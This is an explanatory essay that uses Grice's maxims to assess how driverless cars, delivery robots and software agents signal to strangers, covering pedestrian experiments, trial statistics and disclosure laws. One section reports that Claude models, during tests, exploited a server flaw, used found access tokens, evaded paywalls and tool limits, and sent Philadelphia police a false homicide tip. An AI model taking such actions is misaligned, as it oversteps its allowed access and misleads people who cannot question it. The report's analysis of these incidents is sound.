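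It would be safer to use the same software to decide how the car brakes. If the software detects that a pedestrian is hesitating, the car could brake more firmly or stop sooner. The lamp would still come on for every confirmed yield, so the car would adapt to the individual without changing what the lamp means to everybody else.

### What the designers still have to supply

All these rules need a model of the pedestrian. A camera can detect a foot leaving the kerb, but not whether somebody is 80% or 97% sure. The planner has to estimate this from average behaviour, which may fit few of the people the car meets. If it assumes that everybody waits until they are 95% sure, it will not anticipate the person who sets off at 75%, after one second of braking, when the car's plan may still change. The software should therefore protect people who cross earlier than its model predicts, and use the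 model only to decide how to help the rest.

Somebody also has to decide how many seconds of delay a broken promise is worth. Grice ranked quality above the other maxims, but his ranking does not settle whether the figure is 10,000 or a million. Designers cannot just copy ordinary speakers either. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, found in an experiment that when truth and usefulness conflicted, people traded one against the other by degrees, without putting either first. That may be harmless when somebody rounds off the time, but a car company that did the same could trade a pedestrian's safety for a shorter queue. It would be better for regulators to set a maximum rate of broken promises and let companies optimise speed only within it.

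Finally, the calculation depends on the car and the pedestrian agreeing on what the signal means. Some versions of the rational speech act model allow for a listener who is unsure what a word means, so they can be used to estimate how much value a signal loses to that uncertainty. Suppose the lamp comes on in 95% of yields and 2% of non-yields, but a pedestrian thinks there is a 30% chance that it has nothing to do with yielding and is lit half the time regardless. Seeing it lit then raises their belief that the car will yield from 60% to only 88%, which is not enough for them to cross at once. If the lamp and the braking are independent pieces of evidence, one second of visible braking raises their belief to just over 95%, so the signal saves them 1.5 s instead of 2.5 s. A better planner cannot recover the lost second, because it would not make the pedestrian any surer of what the lamp means.

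## Testing whether the signals work

The planner's calculation used invented figures for how much waiting a lamp saves and how often it misleads people. Real figures have to come from experiments and from the cars' own records.

An experiment should compare the whole signalling policy, including when the lamp stays dark, with the same car braking in the same way without a lamp. It needs encounters in which the car yields, to measure how much the policy reduces waiting. It also needs encounters in which the car does not yield, to measure how many more people step out. If the car always yielded, a lamp that made everyone cross sooner regardless of what the car was doing would appear to work well.

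### What each measure can show

| Measure | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing start time | Whether the signal saves waiting when the car yields | Whether stepping out was safe |
| Unsafe crossings | Whether people step in front of a car that isn't stopping | Very low rates, unless there are a great many trials |
| Gaze | Whether people looked at the signal, and for how long | Whether they understood it |
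| Stated trust | Whether people like the signal and feel safe | Whether they act on it, or whether it deserves their trust |
| Comprehension without instruction | Whether a stranger can interpret the signal | Whether people could learn it, or use it in time |

Researchers sometimes measure crossing start time from different moments. Suppose a lamp comes on, and a pedestrian notices the car after 1 s, begins to step out after 3 s and enters the car's lane after 4 s. Loew, Graefe and colleagues (2022), in *Go Ahead, Please!*, would record 3 s because they measure from when the lamp comes on. Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*, would record 2 s because they measure from when the person sees the car. *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* uses the moment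 the pedestrian enters the lane.

Unsafe crossings are the most direct evidence of danger, but researchers cannot drive a real car at somebody who has been told to trust its signals, so they mostly count these crossings in simulators. Participants there usually gain nothing by hurrying, unlike someone who is late for a train. Wintersberger, Löcken and Dey (2024), in *Interaction between automated vehicles and other road users*, summarise one exception, a virtual-reality game that varied the monetary benefit of jaywalking. Its players jaywalked more often in front of automated vehicles.

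Gaze is hard to interpret because looking at the car for less time can mean either that participants understood it quickly or that they stopped checking. An experimenter could distinguish the two by adding something else that participants need to notice, such as a cyclist in the far lane.

Trust ratings partly reflect how the researchers programmed the car. In *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, the car stopped for each of 32 people four times in a row. Afterwards, 24 of them said they were more confident about meeting an automated car on foot, and only one was less confident. Overtrust also produces high ratings, so a better sign that a signal works is that trust falls after the signal has been wrong.

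The experimenter should test comprehension after a participant's first encounter with the signal and before explaining anything, because a person can see a signal for the first time only once. The question should be open, such as "What did the light mean?", because "Did the light mean that the car was giving way?" contains the answer.

### Laboratory and street

In 2019 the evidence for external interfaces looked stronger in laboratories than outdoors. Rouchitsas and Alm reviewed 20 studies in *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication* (2019). Eight used screens, seven used virtual reality and five used physical prototypes. In virtual reality, people generally felt safer or decided sooner when the car had an interface. Results with the prototypes were mixed. Passers-by in a parking area could not work out what a light display on a car's roof meant,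 and a display on another car's grille had no effect on how quickly people decided to cross. In other outdoor studies, people felt safer or more confident with an interface.

These studies tested different signals, and most of the outdoor ones relied on opinions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the setting. Tran and colleagues describe the same contrast in 2026, but they cite the 2019 review for it, so they do not confirm it independently. They also found little research outside the laboratory. Of the 620 publications they reviewed, only 10 examined deployed vehicles or on-road tests. Malfunctions, misleading signals and similar problems were the subject of 14.

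Martín Serrano and colleagues made a more direct comparison by having 18 people use a real crosswalk at the University of Alcalá in Spain and a virtual copy of it. A car approached at 30 km/h and braked at 0.9 or 1.8 m/s². A light strip on its bumper was either off or changed from red to green as the car braked. Participants stood with their backs to the road, turned round when the car was about 40 m away, and walked across when they were ready.

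Without the light, people decided to cross while the car was farther away on the real street than in virtual reality. With the light, the two settings did not clearly differ. When the car braked hard, the light led people to cross earlier in virtual reality but not on the street. On the street, people started crossing earlier when the car braked gently without the light than when it braked hard with the light.

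So virtual reality seems to have favoured the interface partly by making people more hesitant without it. This could be because a slowing car was harder to judge in a headset that showed only 15 to 20 frames per second. Half the participants had never worn one, and Martín Serrano and colleagues suggest adjusting the virtual light's brightness to match the real one. (They put the certainty that people were more cautious in virtual reality without the light at over 99%, but they reached this by combining measures from the same 18 people as if they were independent, so it is probably too high.)

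Virtual reality is therefore more useful for comparing signals than for estimating how much time a signal saves on a street. It is less clear how virtual reality distorts tests of false signals. People in a headset may rely on the light more than they would on a street, which would exaggerate the danger, but a real car's motion might be no easier to judge at night or in rain.

### Two experiments with real cars

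The larger street experiment at Alcalá, *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, used 32 people and a car that drove itself. A backup driver sat hidden behind the sun visor and did not intervene. In a warm-up run the car passed without stopping, so participants had some reason to think it might do so again. It stopped in the four remaining runs, which tested two kinds of braking, each with the light on and off. The researchers had told participants that a green light meant the car had detected something in its path and was acting accordingly.

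| Braking from 30 km/h | Confidence that the car would stop, light off | Confidence, light on | Effect of the light on entering the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle, over 40 m (0.86 m/s²) | 5.3 out of 7 | 6.2 out of 7 | People entered while the car was farther away |
| Hard, over 20 m (1.73 m/s²) | 4.7 out of 7 | 5.3 out of 7 | No significant difference in distance |

(The confidence figures are averages worked out from the published counts of answers.)

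The light made people more confident whether the car braked gently or hard, but it led them to cross earlier only when the car braked gently. Asking people only for their opinions would have made the light seem successful in both cases. When the car braked hard, people entered the lane with less time to spare if the light was on, measured as the time the car would have taken to reach them at its current speed. This was one of dozens of comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance.

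This fits the maxim of quantity, since braking at 0.86 m/s² is very hard to see. But in Braunschweig, a pulsing light saved about a second when the van braked at 1.73 m/s², the same rate as the harder braking in Alcalá. Researchers described this rate as gentle in Braunschweig and aggressive in Alcalá. Participants in Braunschweig also knew that the pulse meant "yielding", whereas the green light in Alcalá had a vaguer meaning. The explanation people receive may therefore matter as much as the light.

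Loew and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by explaining nothing. They told 30 people, mostly students, that they were testing the accuracy of GPS tracking, and sent them round a marked course on the grounds of the Technical University of Munich. Each person encountered a car 12 times, with its driver hidden under a seat cover. The car approached at 20 km/h, began braking 7 m from the person and stopped 4 m away.

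| Light on the car | Average start of crossing after braking began |
|---|---|
| None | 2.3 s |
| Band pulsing slowly, meaning "I'm letting you go ahead" | 1.4 s |
| Lit segment following the pedestrian, meaning "I saw you" | 1.7 s |
| Pulsing band plus a lamp aimed at the pedestrian | 1.5 s |

People were significantly faster with either version of the pulsing band than with no light. They were not significantly faster with the segment that signalled only detection, perhaps because they needed time to infer "I will stop" from "I saw you". But the three lights did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that signalling intention is better than signalling detection.

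The 0.9 s saving is good evidence that an unexplained light can affect behaviour outdoors, but not that it helps people predict a stop. Stopping from 20 km/h in 3 m takes only about 1.1 s, so on the published figures people on average set off after the car had stopped, even with the light. (Such a stop would need braking at 5.1 m/s², and the car's regenerative braking is usually much gentler, so it had probably slowed down beforehand or took longer to stop.) The light may mainly have reassured people that the car would stay stopped.

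The car stopped in all 12 encounters, so participants could learn to ignore the light and walk. Loew and colleagues lost the data from one of their two crossing points, and their published statistics imply that the timing comparison covers only 23 people.

The interviews afterwards revealed problems that the timings did not. Only 13 people had noticed the aimed lamp, and three mistook it for a camera. Some participants described the cyan lights as green, so people may confuse them with traffic lights after all.

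### The Chemnitz shuttle

In July and August 2026, researchers from Chemnitz University of Technology and the Technical University of Berlin tested how pedestrians respond to an automated shuttle on the Chemnitz campus. The German science news service idw published the first results in October in a release titled *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026).

In one study, the shuttle approached at different speeds while appearing to be automated, driven by a person on board, or driven remotely. Participants generally found the encounters safe and comfortable, slightly less so at higher speeds. The driving mode did not significantly affect their experience. The other study varied how the shuttle braked and where it stopped, and both substantially affected people's perceptions.

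These findings fit the view that motion matters more to pedestrians than a status signal does. But the release gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so a modest effect of driving mode could have gone undetected. The reported results also describe perceptions, so they do not show whether anyone would have crossed at a different moment.

### Test cases for the maxims

The experiments so far mostly cover the easiest case, in which a car stops for a single pedestrian. Researchers can derive a fuller set of tests from Grice's maxims, deciding in advance what result would count as failure on each test.

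| What the test checks | Set-up | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | A car yields with and without the signal, using braking that is easy to see and braking that is not | People start no sooner with the signal, even when the braking is hard to see |
| Quality | A car shows the signal but does not yield, in a simulator | The share of people who step out, multiplied by the rate of false signals in service, exceeds a limit set beforehand |
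| Relation | Two people wait, and the car yields to only one | The other person steps out more often than when the car has no signal |
| Manner | People see the signal for the first time from 40 m, with no explanation | Most cannot say that the car is going to stop, or more than 5% think it means the opposite |
| Silence | Cars with and without lamps share a street, and some of the unlit cars yield | After getting used to the lamps, people step out more often in front of unlit cars that are not stopping |

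By the first test, the Alcalá light passes with gentle braking and fails with hard braking, whatever people said about their confidence.

Whether a signal fails the quality test depends both on how many people step out when it is false and on how often it is false. A signal that prompts people to step out when it is true will also prompt some to step out when it is false, so a test that required nobody to step out would reject every useful signal.

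The 5% limit for manner is arbitrary, but the limit for misunderstanding should be stricter than the limit for ignorance, because someone who does not understand a lamp can still watch the car. The silence test has to measure people's behaviour before and after they get used to the lamps, since what they infer from an unlit car depends on what they have learned. If they merely wait longer for unlit cars that do yield, the delay should be weighed against the time saved elsewhere, but it is not a danger.

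There is still no agreed way to run such tests. According to Tran and colleagues, the International Organization for Standardization registered a project on evaluation methods in 2021. Until there is an agreed method, each company can choose tests that its own signal is likely to pass.

### What 300 safe trials prove

Suppose a company runs 300 trials and sees no unsafe crossings. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the company can therefore rule out only rates above about 1%. More generally, the upper limit after n trials with no failures is about 3/n. For a fleet that signals 10,000 times a day, a rate of 1% would mean 100 unsafe crossings daily.

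This also assumes that the trials are independent, which they are not if 30 people each took part in ten. In the extreme case, where each person either always or never crosses unsafely, there are effectively only 30 observations, and the upper limit is about 10%.

Comparing two policies takes even more trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new lamp halves unsafe crossings from 1% to 0.5%, a company would need about 4,700 independent trials with each policy. An experiment with 30 people is too small to show that a lamp is safe, though it can show that the lamp saves a second.

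A company also can't simply run more trials until it has enough. Showing directly that a car meets the planner's stricter limit, about one broken promise in 500,000, would take 1.5 million trials without a failure. Martín Serrano and colleagues likewise say that real driving tests alone cannot demonstrate safety.

A more practical approach is to measure separately how often the signal is false and what share of people step out when it is. Measuring the share who step out takes few participants because the share is high. In the Leeds simulator it was 36%, and with 53 people the true figure could be as high as about 50%. The rate of false signals can be measured in ordinary driving, since the car can record every time it lights the lamp and then fails to stop. If half of people step out, false signals must be rarer than 1 in 250,000. Establishing that would take 750,000 signals without a false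 one, which a fleet that signals 10,000 times a day would reach in 75 days.

During those 75 days, the company would need to keep the signal hidden from pedestrians, for example by only logging when the lamp would have lit, because otherwise it would be testing an unproven signal on the public. The log would not show which people wrongly think the car is stopping for them, so somebody would have to review video of who was waiting nearby. If the company changes the software that decides when to yield, the earlier count is no longer direct evidence about the new version.

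## Other AI agents that strangers cannot question

A car company can count its false signals because each car's lamp has one meaning and lights up under a rule that designers wrote in advance. Few other AI agents are so simple. Delivery robots meet people on pavements, where there are hardly any agreed signals. Software agents, which carry out computer tasks on their own, can write almost anything to people who have never heard of them. People who never chose to deal with either kind of agent have to work out what it is doing, usually without being able to ask.

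| | Car at a kerb | Delivery robot on a pavement | Software agent writing to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does motion show the plan? | Yes, after a few seconds | Yes while it is moving, but not once it has stopped | There is no motion |
| Is there a shared code? | Some, such as indicators and headlamps | Very little | Yes, ordinary language |
| How fast must people act? | In seconds, at the risk of their lives | In seconds, but both sides can usually stop safely | Usually in hours or days |
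| Who can be asked afterwards? | The operator | The operator, if the robot carries its name | Nobody, unless the message names someone |

The software agent has by far the richest signalling code, since it can write in sentences. This is part of the problem, because when people read a fluent sentence, they assume that a person wrote it for a reason, whereas an unfamiliar lamp puzzles them.

### Delivery robots

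Starship Technologies, one of the largest operators of delivery robots, runs six-wheeled machines that carry food and groceries at up to about 6 km/h. A robot braking from that speed at 2 m/s² stops in 0.7 m, in less than a second. Pedestrians therefore don't face the long gap they face with a car between its decision to stop and the moment they can tell. A false signal also does less harm, because a 35 kg robot at 6 km/h has about a three-thousandth of the kinetic energy of a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h. The robot could still trip somebody who is frail or cannot see it.

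When a robot and a pedestrian approach each other, the main question is which side each will take. If they are 10 m apart and the pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s, they meet in a little over three seconds. The robot can show which side it will take by moving there early and staying there. Goffman saw pedestrians give each other this kind of critical sign. A flashing arrow would add little and could leave people unsure whether it meant their left or the robot's.

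It can be hard to tell why a robot has stopped. It may be giving way, waiting to cross the road, waiting for help from a remote operator, or broken. Stopping can also cause harm. In *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot* (2019), Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, described being stuck in the road because a Starship robot had stopped on the kerb ramp. A car that stops for a pedestrian leaves them the space they need, but this robot was blocking it. A lamp that meant "I have stopped for you" would have been accurate, but it would not have helped her get out of the road.

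Under the maxim of quantity, robots should therefore use explicit signals mainly when they are standing still. The most useful signals would show whether a robot is waiting to cross or stuck, and how to get it moved.

Starship's robots carry lights, a speaker and a flag on a thin pole. The flag makes a low robot easier to notice but does not show what the robot will do. The speaker may be more useful, because a remote operator who is listening can answer a bystander through it. Other companies give their robots faces. Kiwibot has used animated eyes on a screen, and Serve Robotics' robots have round, lit eyes. People tend to treat eyes as a sign of what a robot has detected, so eyes that move only for decoration can suggest that it has noticed somebody when it has not.

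There is much less evidence about signals on robots than about lamps on cars. Tran and colleagues included delivery-robot companies among the 47 firms whose designs they searched for, but most of the experiments they reviewed concerned cars. The International Organization for Standardization is developing ISO 4448, a series of standards for mobile robots in public areas, and published an overview in 2024. The series covers robots on pavements and at kerbs, including how they should behave around people and communicate with them. A voluntary standard could give robots from different companies the same signals, which would help most in cities with several operators.

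Observations of robots on real streets show how people manage without such a code. In *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) analysed video of delivery robots and found that many people barely responded to them. The robots got through partly because the people around them made room. This shows that most pedestrians can cope, but not that they understood the robots, because people can step aside without knowing a robot's plan. A pedestrian who cannot step aside may urgently need to know it.

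### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed several cases in which its Claude models had acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, bypassing restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to evade a tool's limits.

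In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages as part of an automated test, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of a suspect. The message ended by inviting the police to get in touch, but the model left the name and contact fields empty.

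A detective could draw several false conclusions from this. The form is for people who know something about a killing, so anyone who uses it cooperatively presumably does. The detective could also infer from "matching the description" that the writer has seen a description, from "I recall" that the writer was there, and from the invitation to make contact that somebody is willing to answer questions. The empty fields did not show that the message was false, because a frightened witness might leave them blank too.

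According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic said that Claude seems to have been producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. This is plausible. The words would have been harmless in a file of test data, but they became testimony on a police form meant to collect information from witnesses.

The case also differs from a faulty lamp because designers chose the lamp's message in advance, whereas nobody at Anthropic had decided that Claude should tell the police about a murder. Claude composed the message itself. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out forms. A company can test one lamp rule over many encounters, but it cannot test every sentence an agent might write.

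A pedestrian can check a driverless car's signal by watching whether the car slows, but the police had no similar way to check the message and could not reach its sender. Their spam filter caught it, so it never went to investigators. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reports that Anthropic found out only on 28 September, 72 days after the submission. It told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). The department called the delay "unacceptable" and objected to an AI presenting invented information as if it came from a person who knew about a homicide.

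The police could have learned what they were dealing with only from the message itself. It would have had to state the sender's status and purpose, for instance, "This is an automated test by Anthropic. It contains no information about the case." But a detective has no use for that message, so by the maxim of relation the model should not have sent it. This suggests that software agents in general should not send a message that would be pointless once the recipient knew who sent it and why. An agent could still request a medical appointment, because a clinic can act on the request after learning that software is writing for a named patient.

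Labelling AI messages would also change how people read unlabelled ones, much as lamps change how people read a car with its lamps off. Suppose, with invented figures, that software sends half the tips a police force receives. Labelling 90% of the software's tips would raise the chance that an unlabelled tip came from a person from 50% to 91%. The labels help the police overall, but they make any false tips the software sends without a label more convincing.

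Some of the other incidents fit the maxims less neatly. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, relays a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form, and that the department processed none of them. These raise the same problem as the tip, since an official would assume that each application came from somebody who wanted a visa. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings of a local government's property map and used them to send requests straight to the server. A token signals to a server that its holder has permission. Because these tokens were genuine, the server could not tell that Claude lacked permission to use them.

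Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. That protects strangers from the company's tests, but agents that work for customers still have to contact people who did not ask to hear from them.

### What the law requires an AI to disclose

Several laws already require AI systems to identify themselves, though mostly to customers and users.

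| Law | Applies from | When people must be told |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | July 2019 | When hiding that a bot is a bot would deceive people in order to sell them something or influence their vote |
| Utah's AI disclosure law | May 2024, amended May 2025 | When a consumer clearly asks, and without being asked in some high-risk professional services |
| California's companion chatbot law | January 2026 | When a reasonable user would otherwise think the chatbot was human |
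| European Union's AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | When an AI system interacts directly with people, unless it is obvious that it is an AI |

California's bot law would not cover a tip like the one in Philadelphia, which involved no sale or vote and, according to Anthropic, no intent to deceive. Utah's general rule applies only when a person asks, so it doesn't help someone who has nobody to ask. The companion law protects people who are already talking to a chatbot.

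The European rule comes closest to what a stranger needs. Providers must design their systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the first interaction, and the information must be clear and easy to distinguish. This writes the maxim of manner into law and adds a deadline. But it is unclear whether an official who reads a submitted form days later is interacting directly with the system that filled it in. The rule also requires disclosure only of the system's status as an AI, much as a marker lamp shows only that a car is driving itself. A detective who learned that an AI had written the tip might still wonder whether it was relaying a real witness's account.

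Stan reports that, after Anthropic's disclosure, White House officials said AI firms must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models. Notification gives people someone to question afterwards, but it cannot help them interpret a message when it arrives, and it depends on the company noticing what its agent has done.

### Grice's maxims for conversational AI

Researchers have applied Grice's maxims to AI systems more often in conversation than in dealings with strangers. *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens* (Panfili, Duman and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 23 people who already used Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, at home. The participants made requests in a laboratory, rated the replies from 1 to 5 and discussed their ratings with a researcher. The team, mostly Amazon employees, then searched 2,279 exchanges for possible breaches of the maxims.

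| Maxim | Possible violations |
|---|---|
| Relation | 471 |
| Quantity | 135 |
| Manner | 109 |
| Quality | 7 |

Irrelevant replies were the most common problem and seemed to frustrate participants most. Participants also complained when Alexa told them too little, for example when it mentioned only red bananas in reply to a question about kinds of banana. They generally did not complain when it told them too much, and one gave the highest score to a reply that read out the whole opening paragraph of an encyclopaedia article on astronomy.

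The low count for quality is less reassuring than it looks, because the seven violations received an average rating of 4.71. Someone who asked about the weather in Mordor, the fictional land in *The Lord of the Rings*, got a forecast for Vidor, Texas, and gave it a 5. Another person gave a 5 to the claim that Seattle's highest point is Mount Rainier, which is about three hours' drive away. High ratings are as poor a guide to accuracy here as they are for a car's lamp.

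Miehling and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models in Dialogue*, add two maxims to Grice's. Benevolence concerns avoiding harmful content, and transparency requires a system to be open about the limits of its knowledge and abilities. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, used Gricean maxims to help an AI agent interpret unclear instructions. The agent worked with a person towards a shared goal in a simple grid world, and completed tasks more accurately with the maxims than without them.

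Most of this work assumes that the user can ask again. The person who wanted more bananas could have repeated the question, and a partner in a grid world can reword an instruction. These studies therefore show how to make a conversation go well, but give little guidance on a single message to someone who cannot reply. An agent that interprets its user's wishes well may even cause other people more trouble if it pursues those wishes without considering who else they affect.

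Rules about politeness transfer better. *Towards a Sociolinguistics-Based Framework for the Study of Politeness in Human-Computer Interaction* (Bar-Or, Regev and colleagues, 2022) combines Grice's maxims with the linguist Robin Lakoff's rules, the first of which is "Don't impose", meaning stay out of other people's business, or at least ask before dealing with their property. The paper also discusses Brian Whitworth's principle of openness, under which polite software introduces itself and states its business, as a polite visitor would, which covers both status and purpose. The paper's experiment, a cooperative computer game, only partly supports the framework, because participants noticed the difference in politeness but the attempt to vary clarity failed.

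Panfili and colleagues proposed a similar rule, a maxim of priority under which human initiative comes first, because their participants particularly disliked it when Alexa started an exchange or made suggestions they had not requested. The case for such a rule is stronger for the Philadelphia police, who had not chosen to deal with Claude and could not switch it off, than for people who had chosen to keep such a device at home and had that control.
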